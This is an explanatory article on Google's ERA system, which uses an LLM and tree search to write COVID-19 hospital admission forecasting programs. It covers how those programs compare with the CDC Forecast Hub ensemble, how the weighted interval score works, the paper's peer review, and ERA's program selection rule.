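# ERA's COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts and the CDC ensemble

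## The forecasting task and the ensemble to beat

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system in which a large language model writes scientific programs and a search algorithm selects which one the model rewrites next. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) report that ERA's forecasting models predicted US COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024-25 season with less error than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble. They compare the forecasts over the season and, separately, over three forecast dates in April 2025.

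For the season-long comparison, ERA produced a new model for each period. The resulting series of forecasts, which Aygün and colleagues call Google Retrospective, had an average error score of 26, compared with the ensemble's 29. Their abstract's count of 14 models that beat the CDC ensemble comes from a separate comparison, which covered only the three April dates.

Short-term forecasts of infectious disease predict a count, such as hospital admissions, for the next one to four weeks and state how uncertain the prediction is. CDC's *Behind the Model* lists uses for hospitals such as buying supplies, arranging extra staff and timing elective surgery. The agency began its influenza forecasting challenge in 2013 and has supported a COVID-19 counterpart, the Forecast Hub, since March 2020. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the Hub through the worst of the pandemic, and CDC's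 own forecasting center coordinates it now. CDC's repository for the project opened on 17 September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, so ERA was tested during the Hub's first season in its present form.

### What a team submits each week

Teams file their forecasts by 11 pm Eastern time each Wednesday. Under the rules in CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* repository, each round carries the date of the following Saturday, the reference date. The horizon is the number of weeks between the reference date and the end of the week in question:

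target end date = reference date + 7 × horizon (in days)

For example, the round due on Wednesday 2 April 2025 has a reference date of Saturday 5 April. Horizon 0 is the week ending that Saturday, three days after the forecast is due, and horizons 1, 2 and 3 are the weeks ending on 12, 19 and 26 April. Teams may also send a national forecast and an estimate for the week just past. The ERA comparisons leave both out and use horizons 0 to 3 for 52 jurisdictions: the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico.

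For each jurisdiction and horizon, a team gives 23 quantiles instead of one number. The quantile at level 0.9 is the count that the team thinks the true figure has a 90% chance of not exceeding. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, part of a course on infectious disease forecasting, lists the levels as 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. The quantile at level 0.5 is the median, and the other 22 form 11 pairs that bound intervals around it. For example, the values at 0.025 and 0.975 bound a 95% interval.

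Here is part of what a team might send for Massachusetts in that round. The numbers are made up, and the table has seven of the 23 levels.

| Quantile level | Week ending 5 April (horizon 0) | 12 April (horizon 1) | 19 April (horizon 2) | 26 April (horizon 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 88 | 74 | 62 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 88 | 78 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 109 | 100 | 92 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 115 | 110 | 106 |
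| 0.75 | 131 | 132 | 133 | 134 |
| 0.9 | 143 | 150 | 158 | 167 |
| 0.975 | 157 | 173 | 190 | 209 |

This team expects admissions to decline slowly, from 120 to 106, but its uncertainty grows quickly. The 95% interval is 69 admissions wide for the current week and 157 wide three weeks later. The team also gives a one-in-four chance that admissions in the last week will exceed 134, which would be a rise instead of a decline.

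The file is longer than the table because every number gets its own row, with columns for the reference date, horizon, place, quantile level and value. This layout was standardized by hubverse, an open-source project that maintains tools for forecasting hubs. One state takes 92 rows (23 quantile levels at four horizons), and all 52 jurisdictions take 4,784. Because the layout is fixed, anyone can score two teams on identical terms or combine their forecasts.

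The forecasting target is the weekly total of new hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19, as reported by hospitals to CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN). According to CDC, admissions are worth forecasting because they are widely reported, they are common enough to model (deaths are rarer), and hospitals can respond to a surge by, for example, adding staff or delaying elective surgery. NHSN publishes a preliminary figure for each week on Wednesday, the day forecasts are due, and the official figure on Friday. Teams forecasting live therefore work from the preliminary figure, while anyone repeating the exercise months later can use cleaner data.

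All the Hub's models take the NHSN admissions history as an input. Some add other signals, such as the amount of virus in wastewater. ERA's models received only that history and each jurisdiction's population.

### How the Hub builds its ensemble and its baseline

Both comparisons are against the Hub ensemble, a single forecast that CDC makes from the teams' submissions. For each place, horizon and quantile level, CDC takes the median of the values from all eligible models.

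Suppose three teams forecast Massachusetts for the week ending 26 April. Their 0.9 quantiles are 167 from team A, 240 from team B and 150 from team C. The ensemble uses the median, 167, as its own 0.9 quantile. If team B had mistakenly entered 2,400, the median would still be 167, but the mean would have risen from 186 to 906. At the 0.5 level, teams A, B and C give 106, 118 and 121, so the ensemble uses team B's 118. Because its quantiles can come from different teams, the ensemble need not match any one team's forecast.

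The method has drawbacks. It gives a team with a very poor record as much weight as the best team in the Hub, and CDC acknowledges that other ensembles give more weight to models with better records. A median also cannot correct an error that most of the teams share. If all of them misjudge how easily the virus spreads, or train their models on data that miss the same part of the population, the ensemble will be wrong too.

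CDC's description mentions a change from February 2026, so strictly it documents the current ensemble, not the one from the 2024-25 season. But the use of a median goes back to July 2020, when the earlier, university-run COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped averaging its models and switched to the median. That hub's documentation is otherwise a poor guide to the present one, because the earlier hub collected daily hospitalization forecasts up to 28 days ahead and had separate ensembles with separate entry rules.

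The Hub also runs a second reference forecast, the Hub baseline, which contains no epidemiology. Its median for every horizon is the latest observed count. The intervals around such a median are usually based on how much the series changed from week to week in the past. If the latest count is 124 and one past weekly change in ten was a rise of more than 18, the 0.9 quantile for the next week is about 142. Later weeks get wider intervals because the changes accumulate. The baseline is meant to identify models that add nothing, and a surprising number of models fail to beat it.

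### Why the ensemble is hard to beat

The best evidence on this is a few years old and concerns deaths. In April 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published an evaluation of forecasts from the university-run hub, which had collected tens of millions of predictions from more than 90 research groups. The evaluation covered April 2020 to October 2021 and scored the hub's ensemble, a naive baseline, and 27 models whose teams had submitted complete death forecasts throughout. According to UMass Amherst's announcement, the evaluation showed that the ensemble had given the most consistently accurate predictions of pandemic deaths, both for the states and for the country.

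Only about two-thirds of the 27 models were more accurate than the baseline, which assumes nothing will change. The other nine or so did no better than the baseline, even though they were established models whose teams forecast regularly. The individual models' skill also varied widely by place, period and horizon, and accuracy fell as the horizon grew. The ensemble's advantage was that it seldom performed badly. Ensembles also outperformed other approaches in the same hub's case forecasts, across some 9.7 million state-level forecasts by 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021.

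The ensemble does not win every week. As CDC points out, a model that accounts for a new variant before the others do can beat it for a while, but it is difficult to know in advance which model will do so and when. This difficulty is the main reason the ensemble is hard to beat. After a season is over, somebody can nearly always find a model that would have done better, so a win over the ensemble is useful only if the forecaster had a rule for picking the model beforehand. The validity of both ERA comparisons depends on how well they meet this requirement.

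It is less clear how well the older record applies to 2024-25. Weekly admissions are a different target from pandemic deaths, and fewer models were being submitted. When Aygün and colleagues looked for submitted models to replicate, they found 16. They excluded three that relied on outside forecasts or other data and five from a single team that did not cover every horizon, which left eight. A median of a dozen or so models has fewer independent errors to cancel than a median of several dozen. The Hub ensemble was still the obvious forecast to measure against, but it may have been somewhat easier to beat than its reputation from 2021 suggests.

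### Four kinds of model inside the Hub

CDC sorts the Hub's models into statistical models, which extend patterns in past data, and transmission models, which represent how infection spreads between people. Four of the eight models ERA replicated give a fair idea of the range.

UMass-ar6_pooled is an autoregressive model: it predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values, in this case the last six weeks. It first takes the fourth root of every count. With $z_{l,t}$ for the fourth root of admissions in place $l$ and week $t$, the core of the model is

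$$z_{l,t} = \phi_1 z_{l,t-1} + \phi_2 z_{l,t-2} + \dots + \phi_6 z_{l,t-6} + \varepsilon_{l,t}$$

The model is "pooled" because its six weights $\phi$ are the same for every place. The random term $\varepsilon$ has its own variance in each place, so the intervals can be wider where admissions are more erratic. The fourth root makes it possible to share the weights by bringing small and large states closer in scale. Counts of 16 and 10,000 differ by a factor of 625, but their fourth roots, 2 and 10, differ only by a factor of five, so the model can learn the same dynamics from both. The team's own summary of the model is three sentences long, and ERA received summaries like it as its instructions for replicating the Hub's models.

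UMass-gbqr uses gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that fits a small decision tree to the data, then adds many more, each making a small correction to the errors left by the trees before it. The "qr" in the name stands for quantile regression, which means the model is trained to predict a chosen quantile rather than the average. The model can learn patterns that no one wrote down as an equation, such as a rise that matters more in December than in June. It can also fit noise, and the short history of COVID-19 admissions makes that a real danger.

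CEPH-Rtrend_covid comes from epidemiology. It rests on the renewal equation, in which new infections this week are the infections of earlier weeks, weighted by how infectious those people still are, multiplied by a reproduction number $R$:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s \ge 1} w_s I_{t-s}$$

A rough example can use admissions in place of infections. If last week's 120 admissions have a weight of 0.7, the previous week's 130 have a weight of 0.3, and $R$ is 0.9, the forecast is 0.9 × (84 + 39), or about 111. The weights come from what is known about the disease, so the main difficulty is estimating $R$ from recent data and guessing how it will change. An error in $R$ compounds with each further week forecast.

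CMU-climate_baseline is the simplest of the four. It uses climatology, a term from weather forecasting that means predicting for a date what past years had around that date. Its forecasts don't adjust to the current wave, so they fail in an unusual season. But the model accounts for the time of year, which a purely autoregressive model does not, and a blip in last week's data doesn't throw it off.

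These models fail in different circumstances. At a sudden turn, the autoregressive model tends to continue the old trend, while the climatology model may already predict the opposite direction because waves have usually ended by that date. Taking the median makes use of this disagreement without anyone having to understand it. Much of ERA's work in the three-date comparison was a search for better ways to combine the same components in a single program.

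### From preprint to *Nature*

The paper first appeared as a preprint in September 2025. *Nature* published it on 19 May 2026, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced it the same day in a Google research blog post, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*. Most of the paper's 42 authors are at Google Research and Google DeepMind, and the others include researchers at Harvard, MIT and McGill. Michael Brenner, who co-led the team and is the corresponding author, holds posts at both Google and Harvard (Harvard SEAS, *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research*). COVID-19 forecasting is one of six scientific problems in the paper, and the contribution list credits five people with it, including Zahra Shamsi, Martyna Plomecka and Marc Coram. The Google authors declare that they hold Alphabet stock. The acknowledgements thank Nicholas Reich, the UMass Amherst professor behind the older hub,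 for comments on the manuscript.

*Nature* also released the referees' reports on *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026), which explain most of the differences between the preprint and the published text. The referees repeatedly raised concerns about the paper's framing and its code. Referee 1 objected that five of the six tasks were predictive modeling, which falls short of "solving scientific problems", and still recommended against publication in the second round. The first submission included the programs ERA had written but not the code for the search that produced them. The authors then supplied a reference implementation, which Referee 7 thought sufficient for applying the algorithm to new problems and Referee 6 called generic and inadequate for reproducing any experiment in the paper.

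The published version softened the preprint's framing. The preprint's abstract described the software for several of the other tasks, including time series forecasting, as "state-of-the-art". The *Nature* abstract uses "expert-level" instead, and the discussion now distinguishes optimizing a predictive model from scientific discovery. The published version also names the system ERA. The claim about 14 models and the CDC ensemble did not change during review.

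Only Referee 7, whom Brenner called a domain expert in a reply dated 23 February 2026, went through the COVID-19 experiments in any detail. Referee 1 listed public health as outside their expertise, and Referee 5 said much the same of all the application areas. Referee 7 asked which scores came from the dates used for choosing models and which from the dates used for testing them. They also asked why the Hub ensemble had beaten Google Retrospective in the three-date comparison, even though Google Retrospective had done better over the season. The supplement to the published paper now includes a table of the date splits, the scores on the selection dates, and plots of the forecasts against what happened.

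Referee 7 wanted those plots because ERA might have been lucky in the period it was tested on. In some periods of the epidemic, the referee warned, a model can improve its score a good deal just by predicting a low, constant number of admissions with a narrow spread.

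## Scoring a forecast that comes with uncertainty

Referee 7 feared that a low, narrow forecast would do well, which depends on how the score works. A forecast made of 23 quantiles can be centered on the wrong value, and its spread can be too narrow or too wide. The Forecast Hub and ERA measure both faults with one number, the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher, Ray and colleagues explained the score for the university-run hub in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), using statistical ideas that go back to around 1970.

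### From one interval to 23 quantiles

Take a single interval from $l$ to $u$ that, according to the forecaster, has a probability of $1-\alpha$ of containing the outcome. For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the outcome turns out to be $y$, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A wider interval always adds more to the score, and an outcome outside the interval adds a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance of the miss and the interval's confidence level. Each admission by which the outcome misses the interval adds 4 to the score for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval.

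The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the penalty, so inside the large brackets, each admission by which the observed count falls outside an interval adds 1, whatever the interval's level. Each admission of interval width adds 0.25 for a 50% interval and 0.025 for a 95% interval.

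Because the Hub's 23 quantiles give a median and 11 intervals, from 98% down to 10%, $K$ is 11 and the divisor is 11.5.

Two intervals are enough to see how the score behaves. Forecast A has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 90 to 110 and a 95% interval of 70 to 140. Forecast B has the same median but is less certain, with intervals of 80 to 120 and 50 to 160. Suppose hospitals admit 120 people. For forecast A:

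- The median is off by 20, which costs ½ × 20 = 10.
- The 50% interval is 20 wide and misses by 10, which costs 0.25 × (20 + 4 × 10) = 15.
- The 95% interval is 70 wide and contains the outcome, which costs 0.025 × 70 = 1.75.

The total is 26.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 10.7. Forecast B's median also adds 10, its 50% interval adds 10 and its 95% interval adds 2.75, for a total of 22.75 and a WIS of 9.1. If hospitals admit exactly 100 people, both scores depend only on interval width, and A does better.

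| People admitted | Forecast | Cost of width | Cost of missing | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | A | 2.7 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| 120 | B | 5.1 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | A | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | B | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |

A scores better for any outcome between 84 and 116, and B scores better outside that range. Evaluators often split the penalty for missing into overprediction and underprediction, which shows whether a model tends to predict too high or too low.

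The WIS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. If a forecaster puts all 23 quantiles on one number, the WIS is the distance between that number and the outcome. A forecast with a WIS of 26 therefore scores as badly as a single-number forecast that misses by 26 admissions.

### Why misstating uncertainty doesn't pay

A forecaster who publishes narrower intervals than they believe in will get a higher, and therefore worse, score on average, even though narrower intervals helped forecast A score 2.7 against B's 5.1. Suppose a forecaster thinks admissions are equally likely to land anywhere from 60 to 140. Their honest 50% interval is 80 to 120. It is 40 wide, and outcomes miss it by 5 on average (half fall outside, by an average of 10), so its expected interval score is 40 + 4 × 5 = 60. Narrowing the interval to 90–110 reduces the width by 20 but raises the average miss to 11.25 and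 the expected score to 65. Widening it to 70–130 also gives 65.

The same holds for any belief and any quantile, and a second way of writing the WIS makes this easier to see. With $q_k$ for the quantile at level $\tau_k$, Bracher and colleagues show that the Hub's version equals

$$WIS = \frac{1}{23}\sum_{k=1}^{23} 2\,\{\mathbf{1}(y\le q_k)-\tau_k\}\,(q_k-y)$$

Each quantile gets its own score, which is a penalty. For the 0.9 quantile, the penalty is 1.8 for each admission by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and 0.2 for each admission by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by one admission therefore reduces the penalty by 1.8 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.2 if the outcome is lower. These changes cancel on average when the outcome has a one in ten chance of being higher, which is what a 0.9 quantile means. At any other value, forecasters can improve their expected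 score by moving toward the 0.9 quantile they actually believe.

Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Until the 2018-19 season, CDC's influenza challenge used an improper score, a version of the logarithmic score that also gave credit for probability placed near the outcome. This version was easier to explain to public health staff.

A proper score favors honest forecasts only on average, so it offers little protection in a short test. During a quiet stretch, the low, narrow forecast that worried Referee 7 can score as well as one from a model that has detected that admissions are quiet. Scores can distinguish the two only in weeks when admissions rise.

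The ordinary logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. It can't be used with the Hub's format because a forecast of 23 quantiles gives no probability for any particular count outside the 98% interval. With more than 50 places to forecast, about one outcome a week will fall outside that interval even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

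The logarithmic score also treats bad misses differently from the WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast F, which expects 60 and gives a 5% chance of more than 118, with a narrower forecast G, which expects 80 and gives a 5% chance of more than 128. The outcome is 190. F does better on the logarithmic score because its heavier tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. G does better on the WIS, with 88.9 against 105.3 for F, because most of its quantiles are closer to 190. The WIS figures come from the *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022).

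A hospital planning its beds would have been better prepared with G, which is the main argument for using the WIS in public health. However, the WIS penalizes overconfidence somewhat lightly. In the 2016-17 influenza season, two models with accurate centers but overly thin tails did comparatively well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

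### Averaging over places and weeks

Each model gets 208 scores for every reference date, one for each of four horizons in 52 jurisdictions. The ERA paper reports their plain mean, which is the usual summary. The mean is still a proper score, but the places and weeks with the largest absolute errors, usually those with the most admissions, influence it most.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, measured how quickly the weighted interval score (WIS) grows with the count. In the European COVID-19 hub's ensemble forecasts of cases and deaths, a tenfold higher prediction went with a WIS roughly seven to eight times as high. Hospital admissions may differ somewhat, but a large state will still affect the overall score as much as several small ones.

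The entries are WIS values for a made-up country of five states, each with about 20 admissions per million people that week.

| State's population | Model X | Model Y | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 million | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 million | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 million | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 million | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mean** | **22.0** | **26.2** | **30.0** |

Model X scores worse than model Y in four of the five states, and no better than the baseline in those four. Its mean score is still clearly better than model Y's, because its lead of 30 in the largest state outweighs its combined deficit of 9 in the other four.

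In the same way, busy weeks influence a mean score more than quiet ones, and long horizons more than short ones. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, report that the baseline's average WIS for the older hub's death forecasts was 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead. The four-week forecasts therefore had about twice as much influence as the one-week forecasts on any mean that pooled the two.

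Which model scores better can depend on the weeks chosen. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Google Retrospective beat the Hub ensemble over the season but did worse on the three April dates, scoring 14.39 to the ensemble's 12.85 (lower is better). Both April scores are far below the season averages, but absolute scores tend to fall when there is less disease, so the drop doesn't by itself indicate better forecasting.

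Bracher and colleagues defend giving large counts more influence on the score. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and they think the score should reflect that. This seems right for a federal agency distributing supplies, but it is much less convincing for a small state's health department, which could pick the worse model for its own purposes if it relied on the national mean score.

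Even people who use the plain mean limit which scores go into it. Cramer and colleagues left out national forecasts because their scores were so large that they would have dominated the averages. They also left out the territories, because predicting close to zero deaths there was easy and would have lowered the average of any model that covered them.

### Relative WIS

Relative WIS accounts for missing forecasts by comparing teams on the weeks they both forecast. Suppose team P skips the winter peak and has an average WIS of 10, while team Q forecasts every week and averages 25. If Q averaged 8 in the shared weeks, P did 25% worse than Q in those weeks, even though P's overall average is lower.

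The calculation therefore compares models in pairs, using only the forecasts they share. For models $i$ and $j$, let $\theta_{ij}$ be the mean WIS of $i$ divided by the mean WIS of $j$ on the shared set. Model $i$'s overall ratio is the geometric mean across all $M$ models, and dividing by the baseline's ratio puts the baseline at 1:

$$\theta_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

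In the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues, the ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, which means its error was 39% lower than the baseline's after adjusting for how hard each model's targets were to forecast. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) also uses relative WIS as its main measure.

The ratio does not remove the influence of large states. If every model forecasts everything, the formula reduces to a model's mean WIS divided by the baseline's mean WIS, so the models rank in the same order as they do by mean WIS. In the five-state example, X gets 0.73 and Y gets 0.87, so X still ranks ahead of Y.

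Calculating relative WIS separately for each state is more informative. X then gets 0.67 in the largest state and 1.00 in the other four, while Y gets 0.92 in the largest and between 0.67 and 0.75 in the others. When Cramer and colleagues did this for deaths, the ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline everywhere. Its relative WIS ranged from 0.4 in New York, much better than the baseline, to 0.9 in Vermont, slightly better.

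### Scores per head and scores on a log scale

Dividing forecasts and outcomes by population before scoring reduces the influence of large states. In the five-state example, X averages 3.20 per million people and Y averages 2.75, so Y scores better. Peak weeks still dominate the average, and the smallest states may now have too much influence because a few chance admissions noticeably change their rates.

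Bosse and colleagues confirm that scaling by population keeps the score proper, because the population is known when the forecast is made. Dividing by the number of admissions that later occurred generally does not, because it penalizes errors more heavily when the outcome is low. A forecaster could then improve their score by shifting every prediction downward.

They propose taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating the WIS. An error on the log scale is roughly a percentage error, so predicting 200 when 400 occur receives the same penalty as predicting 20 when 40 occur. This reduces the influence of both large states and peak weeks.

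Scoring on the log scale also penalizes equal errors in the growth rate equally, whether the rate is too high or too low. Suppose a state has 100 admissions a week and stays at that level. One model predicts growth at a rate of 0.2 a week and another predicts decline at the same rate. After three weeks, the first model's forecast is 182 and the second's is 55. On the ordinary scale the errors are 82 and 45, so the model that overestimated growth gets nearly twice the penalty. On the log scale both errors are 0.6. The ordinary WIS penalizes models heavily for overshooting a peak. It penalizes them fairly lightly for missing the start of a wave, because counts are still low then, even though hospitals have good reason to care about it.

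Bosse and colleagues tried the log scale on seven models from the European hub, covering 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same for single forecasts. It changed noticeably when they averaged scores over places and dates, although the hub's ensemble remained first on both scales. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to influenza in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, judging hospital admission forecasts by a log-transformed relative WIS.

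The log scale works poorly near zero. Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add 1 to every number first. Predicting 3 admissions when 1 occurs then gets the same penalty as predicting 199 when 99 occur, and small states can have too much influence. An interval that reaches zero is also very wide on this scale. Adding a larger number, such as 10, reduces both problems but brings the result closer to the ordinary score.

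Taking the logarithm of a finished score, instead of the values being scored, makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the best score went to a forecaster who understated the true spread by about 10%.

### Coverage

All the measures so far combine how accurate a forecast is with how well it states its uncertainty. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a given interval, measures only the second. About 95% of outcomes should fall inside a model's 95% intervals, and about half inside its 50% intervals.

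These rows are from the death forecasts that Cramer and colleagues evaluated. The median column gives the median's average error relative to the baseline's.

| Model | Relative WIS | Relative error of the median | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% | 53% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 0.72 | 52% | 22% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
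| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% | 11% |

USC-SI_kJalpha had one of the better scores in the evaluation, even though nearly half of all outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. Its medians were accurate enough to make up for this in the WIS. A hospital that prepared for the top of the model's 95% interval would have been less safe than it thought. Covid19Sim-Simulator's medians were 15% better than the baseline's, but its overconfidence cancelled out the whole advantage.

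Coverage can't show which forecast is best, because anyone can cover every outcome with an interval from zero to a million. Coverage can also be good on average but poor when it matters. The ensemble's 90% coverage is for the whole period, but in some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

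### What to ask of an average WIS

An average score means little unless the reader knows which places, weeks and horizons it covers, and whether every competing model forecast all of them. If some did not, the comparison should use only the forecasts that all the models made. The baseline's score on the same set is the quickest way to judge how hard the set was to forecast, since an average of 26 could be excellent in January and poor in April.

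Breaking the scores down by state and by week shows whether the leading model was better in most of them or did very well in a few large ones. If two models rank in the opposite order on the log scale, neither is better for every purpose, and the choice depends on whether the user cares more about total admissions or about catching changes early. A report should give coverage at 50% and 95% alongside the average score, ideally with separate figures for periods of rapid change.

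The hardest question is whether the lead could be luck. Errors in neighboring states tend to be correlated, and forecasts from successive weeks overlap, so the number of scores is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. For example, three consecutive reference dates, four horizons and 52 jurisdictions yield 624 scores per model but cover only six different weeks of admissions. Bracher and colleagues point out that the usual statistical test for comparing two forecasters, the Diebold-Mariano test, has no widely accepted extension to many places at once.

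## How ERA writes and selects a forecasting model

ERA searches for the forecasting program with the lowest mean weighted interval score (WIS) on a set of past weeks. A language model writes a program, and ERA scores it. ERA then uses a fixed rule to choose one of the programs written so far, and the language model rewrites it. Each COVID-19 run produced 2,000 programs this way and kept the best. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model from 2025.

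### The prompt and the function

Each cycle begins with a prompt that describes the task, the data and the metric, and includes the program to be rewritten, its score and its output. The template printed in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* is written like the instructions for a data science contest, and includes the phrase "write the python code to work on a competition". The wording closely follows the prompt from ERA's development, when Google tested the system on 16 practice contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build accurate predictive models. Only one or two of the 16 had much to do with forecasting over time.

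The language model has to fill in one Python function:

`fit_and_predict_fn(train_x, train_y, test_x, config)`

The first input, `train_x`, holds what a forecaster would know about each past example, such as the place and date, and `train_y` holds the outcomes. `test_x` has the same kind of information for the examples to forecast. The function learns from `train_x` and `train_y` and returns predictions for `test_x`. It never receives the outcomes for `test_x`, so it can't score well by copying them.

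The template contains a placeholder that always predicts the average of `train_y`, and the language model replaces it with a real forecasting method. The placeholder returns a single column of numbers, so the template doesn't show how the COVID programs arranged their 23 quantiles.

The fourth input, `config`, holds settings. Along with the function, the language model writes a list of settings to try. A program that averages recent weeks might list windows of three, six and nine weeks. The template forbids the function from testing itself on held-back data, because outside code tests every program the same way and picks the setting that works best for it.

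The language model can add settings that aren't in the description it gets in the prompt. For example, when ERA rewrote the Hub's climatology model, CMU-climate_baseline, for the three-date comparison, it added a `smoothing_factor` that pulls forecasts toward zero. There may be good statistical reasons for shrinking a forecast, but the setting also makes it easy to produce the low forecasts that Referee 7 worried about, if those score well on the validation dates.

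The template also has a slot for describing a method. The searches behind Google Retrospective, the season-long series, ran without a method description. For the three-date comparison, Aygün and colleagues filled the slot with descriptions of the Hub teams' models, among other things. Some of these left many choices to the language model. The one for UMass-gbqr names the technique, gradient boosting quantile regression, and lists four kinds of information to use (recent activity, the place, the date of the forecast and the horizon). The description of CEPH-Rtrend_covid is much more prescriptive. It calls for smoothing the weekly admissions, interpolating them to daily values, estimating the reproduction number with a particular sampling algorithm, and projecting it forward with a drift that depends on current incidence.

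### Running and scoring the program

ERA runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything else. The program makes forecasts for six past reference dates, called the validation dates, and ERA calculates the mean WIS of these forecasts. Each date has forecasts for four horizons in 52 jurisdictions, so the mean covers 1,248 forecasts, which contain 28,704 quantiles in total.

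The plain mean is the search's only measure of quality, so the search gives more weight to large states and busy weeks. ERA would have favored different programs if the researchers had scored them on a log scale.

Many programs fail to run. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* includes the full search tree for another of its tasks, labeling land use in satellite images. Five of the first ten programs in that tree have a score of minus infinity, which evidently marks code that crashed or returned something unusable. Nobody has to repair these programs, because they go to the bottom of the ranking and the search continues from other programs.

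### Choosing what to rewrite next

The simplest rule would be to rewrite the best program every time. The trouble is that the best program so far may be a dead end, while a slightly worse one could be a short step from something much better. ERA's rule therefore adds a bonus for programs that the search has explored less. For each program $u$ in the set $T$ of programs written so far, it calculates

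$$\text{RankScore}_T(u) + c\cdot\frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

and picks the program with the highest total. The first term depends only on the program's place in the ranking:

$$\text{RankScore}_T(u)=\frac{\text{Rank}_T(u)-1}{|T|-1}$$

The worst program has rank 1 and the best has rank $|T|$, so rank scores run from 0 to 1 when there are at least two programs. $V(u)$ is the program's visit count. It starts at 1 and goes up by 1 whenever ERA adds a rewrite of that program, a rewrite of a rewrite, and so on. $N$ is the sum of all the visit counts. The factor $1/|T|$ is a flat prior, which favors no program in advance. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration, and Aygün and colleagues found that $c = 1$ worked well on the Kaggle contests.

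In a made-up tree of four programs, the language model rewrote A to get B, then rewrote B twice to get C and D. The visit counts add up to 9, so the exploration term is (3/4) / (1 + V).

| Program | Rewritten from | WIS | Rank score | Visits | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (start) | 60 | 0 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | A | 34 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| C | B | 38 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
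| D | B | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.38 |

D has the highest total, so ERA rewrites D. Suppose every rewrite of D crashes. Each failure raises D's visit count and shrinks its bonus, but D stays ahead for a while because it is still the best program. After seven failures, D's total is down to 1.06 and C's has reached 1.08, so ERA rewrites C instead.

The rule selects C before B, even though B has a better score, because B's branch has already been visited many times. D and all its failed rewrites descend from B, so they count as visits to B as well, and B's total is only 0.95. C has not yet been rewritten.

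Using ranks instead of raw scores lets the same constant work on tasks with very different scales, but it discards the size of the differences between scores. If D's WIS were 10 instead of 31, its total would be the same, so the search gives a large improvement no more weight than a small one.

The rule is almost greedy at first and becomes less so as programs accumulate. With four programs, the gap between neighboring ranks is a third, which is too large for the exploration term to offset. With 2,000 programs, the gap is 0.0005. If the average program is 20 rewrites away from the start, the exploration term gives a program with no rewrites of its own a bonus of about 0.05, equal to roughly 100 places in the ranking. So late in a run, the next rewrite may start from almost any program in the top 5% that hasn't yet been rewritten.

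### How it differs from tree search in games

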